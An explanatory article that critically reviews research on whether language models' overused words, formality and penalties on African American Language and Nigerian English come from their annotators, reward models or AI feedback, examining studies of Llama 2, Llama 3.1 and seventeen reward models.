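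A larger problem for Hern's theory is that the experiment had no comparison group from richer countries. Even if the preference is real, nothing in the data suggests that Americans or Britons would have chosen differently. The researchers also pooled participants from all the eligible countries, so there is no separate figure for Nigerians. Comparing two countries would take a much bigger study, with about 6,800 ratings from each for an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.4% from 50%, and more if the same people gave several ratings.

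### Age, dialect or haste

Juzek and Ward suggest dialect as one of three possible explanations for the preference, along with the annotators' age and working conditions.

Annotators' age could explain the overused words. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Younger people may have been leading that change, as they often do, and young annotators' choices may have passed the preference on to the models. If so, a young annotator in Ohio would favour the words about as much as one in Lagos.

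The working-conditions explanation is that annotators use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. An annotator comparing two long answers about an unfamiliar subject, for low pay and under time pressure, can't check every claim but can quickly notice which answer sounds more educated. Juzek and Ward point out that many people take fluent writing as a sign of good content, which was more reasonable before machines could write fluently on any subject. They doubt that annotators read many scientific abstracts. They think it more likely that annotators rewarded academic-sounding answers in general and that the habit carried over into scientific writing.

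The 2025 experiment was badly suited to testing this idea because it excluded many of the people most likely to take such shortcuts. The researchers calculated the shortest time in which a person could physically read each text, about 38 seconds for 1,500 characters, and discarded ratings made in less than 40% of that time. They also dropped anyone who failed the attention checks. This is normal practice in psychology, but hurried annotators may be the ones who gave the models their vocabulary. Participants also earned an average of $15 an hour, and the researchers note that they couldn't ethically reproduce the conditions that annotators often face.

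Researchers could separate the three explanations by recruiting younger and older people in several countries and randomly giving some of them a tight time limit. A preference for "delve" that appeared mainly under time pressure, and equally in every country, would support the shortcut explanation. A preference that appeared among Nigerians of all ages, with or without time pressure, would support the dialect explanation. The explanations can also combine. A rushed Nigerian annotator may take "delve" as a sign of education because teachers in Nigeria reward formal words, while an equally rushed American may rely on some other word.

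### "Emphasize" in 24 languages

The overuse extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Nouns such as "importance" were on the list in 20 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

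A dialect of English can explain a preference for a Finnish verb only indirectly, if at all. Multilingual models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, and Juzek suggests that preferences learned mostly from English feedback could spread to the corresponding words in other languages. If so, English-speaking annotators could have influenced the model's Finnish without reading any.

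The pattern also differs between companies. Rankings of overused English words from GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku had a correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical rankings), but the correlation between GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini was only 0.46. Different annotators, example answers or pretraining data could explain this.

The words that recur across languages are also less distinctive than "delve". "Emphasize" and "importance" are ordinary words in every variety of English, and a model that overuses them is mainly describing too many things as important. An instruction to write helpful, informative answers could encourage that habit as easily as an annotator's dialect.

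## Llama 2 and Llama 3.1: a comparison before and after a Nigerian annotation platform closed

The word "delve" is too rare in most corpora to show much about anyone's English, but comparing every word in a text provides far more evidence. Chooi, of Harvard University, published such a comparison in March 2026, the most direct attempt so far to trace a model's style to a named community of annotators. A large annotation platform had stopped serving Nigerian workers in March 2024. Chooi reasoned that Meta's Llama 2, released before then, had probably learned from Nigerian annotators, and that Llama 3.1, released afterward, probably hadn't.

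Tuning brought Llama 2 relatively closer to Nigerian English and took Llama 3.1 relatively further from it. But the difference is very small and is reported without a margin of error. Differences between the two models' training or between the two corpora could also explain it.

### The closure

The platform was Remotasks, which belongs to the annotation supplier Scale AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
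| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 |
| 7–9 March 2024 | Remotasks closes to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan |
| 18 April 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 |

Accounts differ on the exact day. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email to Kenyan workers that gives 8 March, while a former worker's account for the Data Workers' Inquiry gives 9 March. According to the journalist Jon Gold, who summarised an investigation by the news site Rest of World, Scale attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols". Scale also blocked new sign-ups in countries including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

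Chooi left out Llama 3 because Meta released it only about six weeks after the closure, so Nigerians could still have worked on it.

### Measuring distance with word pairs

Chooi gave two standard sets of test questions, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, to the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the four models produced between 220,000 and 260,000 pairs of adjacent words. "It is not raining" contains three such pairs: "it is", "is not" and "not raining".

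Chooi used the written part of the Nigerian ICE corpus, about 400,000 words, for Nigerian English. For American English, Chooi used a sample of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) without the speech and television scripts, which left about 7 million word pairs.

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much two texts differ in their use of word pairs. For each pair, p is its share of all the pairs in one text, q is its share in the other, and m is the average of p and q:

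distance = √(½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 if every pair has the same share in both texts and 1 if the texts have no pairs in common. Suppose two writers used only the pairs "it is" and "it's a", one in the ratio 75 to 25 and the other 25 to 75. Each sum comes to 0.189, so the distance is √0.189, or about 0.43. Real texts are usually further apart, because most word pairs are rare and many occur in only one of the texts. The Nigerian and American corpora are 0.66 apart.

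For each model, Chooi subtracted the distance to the Nigerian corpus from the distance to the American one. A larger difference means the model is closer to the Nigerian corpus relative to the American one.

| Model | Distance to Nigerian corpus | Distance to American corpus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
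| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The final step is a difference-in-differences, a method that economists often use to study the effect of a policy. It compares the change in a group that the policy affected with the change in a group that it didn't, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Here the change is from base to tuned model, and the groups are the two generations of Llama:

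(0.0182 − 0.0149) − (0.0133 − 0.0149) = 0.0033 + 0.0016 = 0.0049

### What moved, and how far

Tuning moved both models further from both corpora. Llama 2 moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian corpus and 0.0066 away from the American one, so it became relatively closer to Nigerian English only because it moved further from American English. Llama 3.1 moved much more, by 0.0176 from the Nigerian corpus and 0.0160 from the American one. Most of this movement probably reflects the drift in register that Milička and colleagues found in tuned models generally.

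The base models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus than to the American one before any annotator had influenced them, although Chooi describes their training text as predominantly American. That gap, 0.0149, is three times the effect Chooi attributes to annotators. The measure must therefore depend strongly on something other than the writers' nationality.

The two base models have matching gaps, which supports Chooi's argument by making it unlikely that pretraining caused the later difference. The match also suggests that the measure is fairly stable. But base models often don't answer questions. When Chooi asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, base Llama 2 described what a good post should contain. When Chooi asked about actors who had started on Broadway, base Llama 3.1 wrote the same paragraph about Broadway twice, which doubled the count of every word pair in it. The agreement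 between the base models is therefore a poor guide to how much the tuned models' scores might vary by chance.

The tuned versions are also slightly more alike than the base versions, with a distance of 0.6011 between them compared with 0.6062. If different annotator pools made the two models less alike, that effect was smaller than the effect of whatever made them more alike, such as both answering in the register of an assistant.

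Chooi doesn't give a confidence interval for any of the distances. A researcher could get one by repeatedly sampling the questions at random and recalculating the distance each time. Running the other sizes of both models would also help, since a real effect of the annotator pool should appear in most of them. Chooi suggests using Llama 2 7B, which is closer in size to Llama 3.1 8B. But even a precise estimate would come from two generations of one company's models, which differ in many ways besides their annotators.

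Chooi also worries that if models write like the annotators' communities, software that detects AI-written text may wrongly accuse people in those communities more often than others. The distances alone can't show this happens, because tuning moved both models away from Nigerian writing. Chooi recommends testing detectors directly on human writing from many varieties of English.

### Contractions and "delve"

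To find out which words lay behind the distances, Chooi gave every word pair a score:

score = (share in Nigerian corpus − share in American corpus) × (change in Llama 2 − change in Llama 3.1)

Each change is the pair's share in the tuned model minus its share in the base model. A high score means the corpora and the models differ in the same direction. The highest-scoring pairs on the Nigerian and Llama 2 side include "it is" and "is not", and those on the American and Llama 3.1 side include "it's a" and "it's not".

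Chooi links this to the status of formal English in Nigeria. Most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, and formal English is a sign of education. Some Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. An annotator who makes these associations might well choose an answer with "it is" over one with "it's".

One objection is that the Nigerian annotators were probably young, and young Nigerians do use contractions. Chooi cites a 2018 survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian university used them in writing. Chooi replies that the survey's existence implies a continuing stigma, and that most of the students who used contractions thought doing so affected their fluency. This reply is weak because the students' writing is better evidence of what they would accept than the existence of a survey about it. However, people who use contractions may still prefer an AI system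 to avoid them.

Another objection is that tuning makes models more formal whoever the annotators are. Chooi answers that a general tendency would have affected both models, whereas Llama 2 moved away from contractions and Llama 3.1 moved towards them. The published scores don't establish that the models moved in opposite directions, because they depend only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose "it's not" fell from 100 to 20 uses per million in Llama 2 and from 100 to 80 in Llama 3.1. Both models would have become more formal, yet "it's not" would still appear on the American and Llama 3.1 side.

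Counts of contractions in the four sets of answers would settle the matter, but Chooi doesn't publish them. The sample answers don't show the pattern, since both tuned models used contractions in their Hawaii blog posts. Llama 2 wrote "I'll share my top cultural experiences" and Llama 3.1 wrote "I'm excited to share with you".

The counts for "delve" are too low to support any conclusion, as Chooi acknowledges. Word pairs containing it rose from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Adjusted for the amount of text, these are eightfold and sixfold increases, which fits the theory. But if base Llama 2 had produced one more such pair, its increase would have been only fourfold. The number of separate uses may be even smaller, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs. Tuned Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, also used "delve" more than tuned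 Llama 2 did.

### Whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2

Meta hasn't said where its Llama 2 annotators lived. AI companies used Scale widely and Meta later bought 49% of it, so Chooi infers that Scale supplied some of them. But Meta bought the stake in June 2025, almost two years after Llama 2, and was far from Scale's only customer. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes OpenAI winding down its work with Scale and cites a report that Google planned to leave too.

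Scale AI writes in *Meta Llama 3.1 Launch Partner* that it provided "a large amount of data" for Llama 3.1's supervised fine-tuning and human feedback. Meta probably used Scale for Llama 2 too, but it also had other suppliers, since it noted that data from different vendors led to markedly different results. Nigerians could have produced a large share of Llama 2's data, a tiny share or none.

It is also unclear how much of the work on Remotasks involved language. The encyclopedia article *Scale AI* describes Remotasks as focused on images and self-driving cars, and a separate platform, Outlier, as focused on language models. But NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* lists copywriting and AI model training among the tasks. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) also states that contractors around the world support the company's human-feedback work.

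Interviews with former workers might not settle the question. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, data workers often don't know which systems they are helping build, and one investigation found Kenyans on Remotasks who didn't know Scale owned the platform.

The closure also didn't necessarily remove every Nigerian annotator. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people with American or European accounts who hire someone abroad to do the tasks and split the pay. But Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Nigerians still can't get onto the most valuable platforms, so the closure probably did reduce their share of the work.

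Data from before the closure in March 2024 could also have influenced Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had at the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used mainly the latest batches, but older data could still have affected the model through SFT, because the reward model chose the best of 10 to 30 machine-written answers to each prompt for use in SFT.

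Hidden workers and old data would make the two models more alike, so they can't explain why the models differ. They do make it harder to treat Llama 3.1 as a model without Nigerian influence.

### Two different training recipes

A difference-in-differences depends on the assumption that tuning would have shifted both models by the same amount if the platform had not closed. That assumption is hard to defend here because Meta changed much of its training between the two models. Chooi acknowledges that the SFT data may have differed.

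| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers for SFT | 27,540 from Meta's annotation effort, then answers from the model | Mostly written by models |
| Preference tuning | Selection of the best answers, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | DPO |
| β, the penalty strength | 0.01 for the 13B version | 0.1 |
| Edits by annotators | None reported in comparisons | Some chosen answers improved by hand or by prompting the model |

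The two values of β aren't directly comparable, because Meta rescaled the rewards for Llama 2 and DPO works differently. But a difference in β alone could make two models that learned from the same annotators differ in how often they write "it's".

The 13B model that Chooi tested also learned partly from the 70B version of Llama 2, because Meta generated and selected answers only with the 70B version and then trained the smaller versions on them. In later rounds for Llama 3, Meta's prompts specified the tone, style and formatting of candidate answers. An instruction to sound conversational could have added contractions to the SFT data without any change in the annotators.

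If Nigerians did influence Llama 2, they may have done so through the example answers annotators wrote for it rather than through their preferences. A Nigerian annotator who avoided contractions in those answers would have passed that habit on directly. Llama 3.1 learned much less from human-written answers, so this influence would have faded even if Meta had kept the same annotators. The pattern Chooi found could therefore reflect how some annotators wrote, in which case it would not show what the reward model learned from their choices.

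Meta's quality checks would have removed some kinds of Nigerian influence and left others. Applicants had to score 90% on the first part of a language test to continue, and in a later test they had to agree with Meta's own staff on more than 26 of 31 questions. Reviewers corrected the grammar, spelling and style of the example answers. These steps would catch most nonstandard grammar, but nobody would reject an answer for using "it is" instead of "it's". So formality is one of the few Nigerian traits that could plausibly have survived, which supports Chooi's choice to study contractions. However, Meta might have wanted formal answers anyway.

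A researcher can't correct for differences in how Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained by assuming that models improve steadily from one generation to the next, because Milička and colleagues found that newer and larger models don't necessarily imitate human style better than older and smaller ones.

### Two different corpora

The Nigerian and American corpora differ in genre as well as nationality. ICE, the Nigerian corpus, includes letters and student essays, while COCA, the American one, draws on published and online writing such as fiction, magazines and blogs. Chooi names the genre difference as a key limitation and accepts that it might explain the result better than style does.

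The highest-scoring word pairs seem to differ more by genre than by country. The American list includes "i was", "and then", "trying to" and "like a", which are typical of stories and personal writing. The Nigerian list includes "of the", "such as", "can be" and "by the", which are typical of explanations and reports in any country. If tuning shifted Llama 2 towards textbook prose more than it shifted Llama 3.1, Llama 2 would move towards the Nigerian list without any influence from Nigerians.

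Sample size also affects the distances, because smaller samples make texts look further apart. Two 1,000-word extracts from the same novel share far fewer of their rarer word pairs than two 100,000-word extracts do. The American corpus is about 17 times as large as the Nigerian one, which should make the Nigerian corpus look further from the models. Yet it is closer, so size can't explain the initial gap of 0.0149. But tuned Llama 2 produced about 8% less text than either version of Llama 3.1, which would raise its two distances, possibly by different amounts. Cutting all the texts to the same length would remove this problem.

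Chooi found no Nigerian and American corpora online that matched in genre. But ICE has American texts, and *DialectLLM* (2026) used them along with the Nigerian ones. The study trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on artificial conversations in nine dialects and then tested how well it could identify the dialect of ICE texts from six countries. With nine options, its accuracy was 38.9% before this training and 58.3% after.

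A model trained this way could give a more direct test than word-pair distances, because the researchers removed texts that revealed their origin through place names or currencies. But they also removed texts with no dialect markers. A tuned model's answers to ordinary questions may contain very few markers, so accuracy on those answers would probably be lower.

### Kenyan, Philippine and New Zealand English

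Chooi proposes repeating the analysis with three more varieties of English. Two would be placebo tests, which look for an effect where the supposed cause is absent. If the effect appears anyway, something else must be producing it. The third, Kenyan English, would be a second test of the theory, because Remotasks closed in Kenya too.

| Variety | Why it is useful | What Chooi's explanation predicts |
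|---|---|---|
| Kenyan | Workers lost access | Relatively closer to tuned Llama 2, but not to tuned Llama 3.1 |
| Philippine | Workers kept access | A similar shift in both models |
| New Zealand | Probably very few annotators | No particular shift towards it in either model |

A positive result for Kenyan English would support the idea that the closure mattered, though it wouldn't show which country's annotators were responsible. Kenyan and Nigerian English both developed from British English, and formal writing in the two countries may be similar enough for one to serve as a proxy for the other. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since few Kenyans may have worked on Llama 2.

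The Philippine test can distinguish the effect of the closure from a general change in Meta's training, because Filipinos could work both before and after it. If Llama 2 moved relatively closer to Philippine English and Llama 3.1 moved away, as with Nigerian English, the closure would be a poor explanation. An equal shift in both models would fit Chooi's account. This evidence would be most convincing if the Nigerian result remained when the corpora were matched by genre.

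New Zealand English offers the best check on genre because its ICE corpus follows the same design as the Nigerian one. If Llama 2 also moved relatively closer to New Zealand English when measured against COCA, the American corpus would be the likely source of the result. A researcher could then recalculate the Nigerian gap using the New Zealand corpus instead of COCA. Genre would probably have caused the 0.0049 gap if it disappeared, while the case for a Nigerian influence would be considerably stronger if it remained.

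None of these tests can fully separate the influence of Nigerian annotators from a change in formality, because a more formal model may move closer to every variety of English whose corpus includes formal writing. Dividing each corpus by register would help, because Nigerian influence should bring Llama 2 closer to informal Nigerian letters than to informal New Zealand ones.

Chooi also describes a cleaner experiment. Researchers would start from identical base models, give them the same SFT, and tune each on feedback from a different English-speaking population. The annotators would then be the only planned difference between the models, and researchers would not have to use a platform's closure to infer who the annotators were.

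## How reward models score African American Language

Chooi had to infer preferences from a finished assistant's text, which also reflects example answers and tuning settings. A reward model's scores reflect annotators' preferences more directly. A researcher can write the same answer in two dialects and see which version the model scores higher. Mire and colleagues ran this matched-pair test in 2025 on 17 publicly available reward models, comparing African American Language (AAL) with mainstream American English.

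All 17 models scored program-generated AAL lower, but most scored human-written AAL slightly higher. At least five of the models had also learned from preference data in which no person made the choices. A dialect penalty is therefore poor evidence of who a reward model's annotators were.

### Accuracy on translated answers

Mire and colleagues started with RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. People chose the better answer in some items, while in others the benchmark's makers paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's and counted the strong model's as better. Mire and colleagues removed items with computer code and translated the remaining 1,843 into AAL with two programs. The first applies ten grammar rules, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The second respells words to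 show how speakers might pronounce them.

A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 models got fewer items right in AAL than in mainstream English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about 74 extra mistakes in 1,843 items, and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In the iPhone example, a model called Matter-0.1 ranked a polite refusal first in mainstream English but ranked the answer "1234" first in AAL.

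Reward models lose at least as much accuracy when text is reworded within mainstream English as they do on AAL. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. When Llama 3 paraphrased the prompts and answers, a standard reward model lost 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the type of item. The drop for AAL may therefore come from a general weakness with unfamiliar wording.

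The translation also changed one answer more than the other. "1234" contains no words to translate, while the refusal came out with "deh" for "the" and several missing verbs. In four of the eight examples that Mire and colleagues publish, the worse answer was so short that translation changed at most one word. A model that penalizes odd spelling would get such items wrong even if it had no difficulty with AAL grammar.

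Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. Their training data had numerical ratings instead of pairs, and they added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of a paraphrase)²

The second term penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On open-ended chat, the drop from other changes, such as typing errors, shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. Testing a model trained this way on AAL would help explain the result of Mire and colleagues. If its drop on AAL were also much smaller, the ratings could hardly be the main cause, because both versions of the model learned from them.

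### Machine-translated and human-written AAL

Accuracy measures whether a model can tell a good answer from a bad one in AAL. To test whether a model favours one dialect, Mire and colleagues compared its scores for the AAL and mainstream English versions of each text. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored the mainstream English versions higher, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

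They then repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts by people. Most pairs matched an AAL tweet with a human translation into mainstream English, and the rest came from other online writing and transcribed speech. This time 11 of the 17 models favoured AAL, nine of them significantly, and the other six significantly favoured mainstream English. The gaps ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAL to 0.34 in favour of mainstream English and averaged close to zero.

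Unnatural translation is one likely reason for the difference. Linguistics students who speak AAL had rated the respelling program's output on social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In chatbot answers, the program produced "infermation", "uploat" and "inclusify", which look more like typing errors than AAL. The researchers also used a classifier that estimates how AAL-like a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. The translated answers averaged 0.10, lower than both the human-written AAL tweets at 0.39 and the mainstream versions of those tweets at 0.19.

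Part of that last result must come from register, because the classifier learned from tweets and a chatbot's explanation doesn't look like a tweet, whatever its dialect. Register could also affect the reward scores. AAL is common in tweets and rare in formal explanations of identity theft or blood tests. A reward model could penalise AAL in a formal explanation and accept it in a joke between friends, and each score would be correct for its register.

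The human-written test also has a weakness. The tweets weren't replies to anything, so the researchers scored them with an empty prompt, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how this affects the scores. How a reward model scores two versions of a tweet without a request may have little to do with how it would score two replies to a user.

The human-written pairs also match less closely in meaning than pairs produced by a rule-based translator. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) measured similarity of meaning with an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. The human-written tweet pairs, from the collection that Mire and colleagues used, had an average similarity of 0.92. The rule-based pairs, which came from a different set of texts, scored above 0.98. The human translators probably changed more than the dialect, for instance by spelling out something the tweet left unsaid.

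The results also varied by type of reward model. The three strongest preferences for human-written AAL all came from models tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which score a text by how much tuning changed its probability. That score adds up over every word, so a difference in length between a tweet and its translation could affect it. On average, the 12 models with a separately trained scoring layer favoured mainstream English by only 0.02.

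Researchers could separate the effects of translation and the empty prompt by changing one at a time. They could run the translation programs on the mainstream versions of the tweets and score the results with an empty prompt. If the penalty returned, the programs' output would be the likely cause. They could also score the translated RewardBench answers with an empty prompt to see whether the penalty disappeared.

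A better test would use natural AAL in ordinary conversations. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) says that most earlier research on language models used synthetic or tightly constrained AAL, and uses excerpts from recorded interviews with AAL speakers instead. Reward models could score replies to such excerpts if AAL speakers wrote each reply in both dialects.

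### Replying to AAL in mainstream English

A reward model that matched its users' language would favour African American Language (AAL) replies to AAL prompts. Mire and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of two replies to the same prompt, a mainstream English original and its AAL translation. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models favoured the mainstream reply, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English.

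But the models also favoured mainstream replies to mainstream prompts, by between 0.39 and 0.96. A model that gave lower scores to the translated text regardless of the prompt would produce both results. If the models rewarded replies for matching the user's dialect, their preference for mainstream English should be weaker after an AAL prompt. It was weaker in 13 of the 17 models, but the average fell only from 0.62 to 0.57.

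Language models show a similar tendency without a reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models, and all six assigned higher probability to continuations in mainstream English, even after a passage in AAL. The results were less uniform when the models had to pick a continuation in a multiple-choice test. After an AAL passage, Phi-4 picked AAL 40.1% of the time and Gemma 3 picked it 63.4% of the time. Developers build reward models from language models, so some of the penalty on AAL may be present before any training on preference data.

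### Changing only the prompt

Yang tested ten newer reward models by changing the dialect of the prompt and leaving the answer alone. Each of 1,200 reasoning problems appeared in mainstream English and in AAL, followed by the same correct answer. The measure was

gap = score of the answer after the mainstream prompt − score of the same answer after the AAL prompt

The average gap differed significantly from zero in eight of the ten models, but its direction depended on the task.

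| Type of problem | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also changed between two reward models that the Allen Institute had built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the base model favoured mainstream prompts, with a gap of +0.41, while the one built from the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL, with a gap of −0.19. If both learned from the same preference data, differences between annotators can't explain the reversal.

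A more basic problem is that only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter in a reward model trained on pairs. Suppose a correct answer scores 3 and a wrong one 1 after the mainstream prompt, and 2.5 and 0.5 after the AAL prompt. Yang's gap would be 0.5, but the correct answer leads by two points in both cases, so preference tuning would treat the two prompts alike. A gap in either direction may therefore have no effect on the tuned model.

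Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the request to name the greatest thing ever, as Christian and colleagues had done. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For AAL, the average difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yang takes this as evidence that reward models' scores for dialect depend on context and aren't simply the result of penalties on individual words.

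The comparison is weak because the two lists differ in more than dialect. "Calculate" is on the mainstream list because it appears in mathematics problems, and it would be a strange answer to the question in any variety of English. The difference was larger for Singaporean and Chicano English than for AAL. A general tendency to give low scores to formal or technical fragments as answers to a casual question could explain all three results.

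### Speaking a dialect and approving of it

Even if a reward model reliably penalised natural AAL, its annotators could still include many AAL speakers, because people don't always want a machine to talk the way they do. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAL which variety an AI system should use in situations such as email, text messages and customer service. More of them wanted mainstream English, or the option to switch, than wanted the system always to use AAL. They favoured mainstream English for email and were more open to AAL in casual settings. Most of an ordinary assistant's work is fairly formal, so if people like them had ranked its answers, they might well have taught it to avoid AAL.

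These were answers to general questions, and people might choose differently between two actual replies. But Mire and colleagues cite another study (Finch et al., 2025) in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used mainstream English.

AAL speakers may also reject bad imitations that outsiders would accept. In the second part of the study by Sandoval and colleagues, 228 Black Americans read AI-written and human-written continuations of AAL texts and rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed that each text mocked the way some Black Americans speak. Human continuations of tweets averaged −0.79 and Llama 3's averaged +0.14, although most of the AI-written AAL scored much better than that. A reward model that gave lower scores to "deh" and "infermation" could therefore be matching AAL speakers' preferences.

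Other annotators might penalise AAL out of prejudice. This is plausible because, in the earlier research on toxicity labels, annotators were more likely to call AAL tweets offensive. People in many places could share that prejudice, so the penalty wouldn't show where the annotators lived. It also wouldn't show that they were all white.

The annotators may also have had no opportunity to express a view on AAL. Mire and colleagues ran their AAL classifier on samples from the public datasets behind 13 of the 17 reward models. The average scores were between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's original answers. If almost none of the answers contained AAL, annotators could hardly have chosen or rejected it often enough to teach the model a preference. The model could instead have learned from comparisons within mainstream English that misspelled or ungrammatical answers usually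 lose, and then applied this to AAL.

Researchers could separate the effect of belonging to the AAL-speaking community from the effect of attitudes toward AAL by asking AAL speakers and other Americans to choose between natural replies in AAL and mainstream English, for both formal and casual requests. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. The survey by Sandoval and colleagues suggests that casual requests would be the better test, because AAL speakers may choose mainstream English for a work email, as other people do.

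### Language models as judges of AAL

AI feedback, which developers increasingly use in place of human choices, could produce the same penalty. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, from nine organisations. The texts were 15 short personal introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each written in mainstream English and in AAL with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts without being told the dialect.

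All 19 models were less likely to classify an introduction as professional in tone when it was written in AAL than in mainstream English. The share classified as professional was 77 percentage points lower for AAL on average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick classified 94% of the mainstream introductions as professional and none of the AAL ones.

| Question | Average difference for AAL, in percentage points | Models with a difference in this direction |
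|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

A second experiment suggests that the models reacted more to the language than to the speaker's supposed race. When Törnberg kept the text in mainstream English and changed only the person's name, texts with names common among Black Americans lost less than one point on professional tone and gained three on hireability. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected bias tied to names, which auditors can find more easily than bias tied to dialect.

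The AAL versions were made by applying nine grammatical features to mainstream texts, so they are somewhat artificial, like Mire and colleagues' translations. The models also classified whether the tone was professional, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. AI feedback would pass on the penalty only if the judging model rewarded a professional tone and some of the answers it compared contained AAL.

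### Reward models that learned from AI feedback

Mire and colleagues list the training datasets of the 17 reward models, so the models can be sorted by who or what judged the responses. Many learned at least partly from UltraFeedback, where the judge was GPT-4. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* reports more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on 250,000 conversations.

Two models from the Allen Institute learned only from UltraFeedback. SOLAR, from Upstage, learned from UltraFeedback and from pairs that count a stronger model's answer as better by default. Eurus combined UltraFeedback with two other datasets labelled by models and automatic checks, and Nous Hermes 2 used a separate collection of AI preferences. Seven more models learned from mixtures of human and AI choices. One of these, RM-Mistral-7B, used about 267,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 110,000 based on Reddit votes, along with Anthropic's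 helpfulness comparisons and some smaller sets. The data for the remaining five models are unpublished or of unclear origin.

The table gives the average result for each group. Positive gaps favour mainstream English and negative ones favour AAL.

| Source of the choices | Models | Change in accuracy on AAL | Gap, machine-translated | Gap, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or automatic only | 5 | −4.4 points | 0.70 | −0.23 |
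| Human and AI | 7 | −3.3 points | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Unpublished or unclear | 5 | −4.4 points | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The models trained without human choices penalised translated AAL about as much as those trained partly on them. One of the two models trained only on UltraFeedback had a gap of 0.93, the third largest of the 17. The table shows that a reward model can acquire the penalty without human choices, though OpenAI's annotators may have influenced it indirectly through GPT-4. It can't rule out an effect of human choices, because the groups are small and their models differ in size, starting model and training method.

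SOLAR had the strongest preference for human-written AAL of any model in the study, at 0.65 standard deviations, but the choices it learned from came from GPT-4 and an automatic rule. Someone who inferred the annotators' dialect from that score would wrongly conclude that many of them spoke AAL.

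## What each training stage does to dialect features in open models

Some developers publish a copy of their model after every training stage. Outsiders can compare these copies to see which stage produced the model's treatment of a dialect, which they can't tell from a finished reward model or assistant alone. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 10 open lineages, each consisting of a base model and the successive versions trained from it.

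Tuning made the models answer almost everyone in standard English. The underlying probabilities changed less uniformly, with preference tuning favoring British and Australian spelling over AAL and Singlish. But nearly all the preference labels came from AI models or automatic rules, so this difference is very weak evidence about any population of annotators.

### Twin requests and the convergence ratio

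Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests, such as questions, small talk and pleas for advice, and used rules to produce versions of each with the same content. Six versions represented British English, Australian English, AAL, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. The others were in standard American English, informal standard English and formal standard English. For example, one AAL request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", where the standard version has "keeps".

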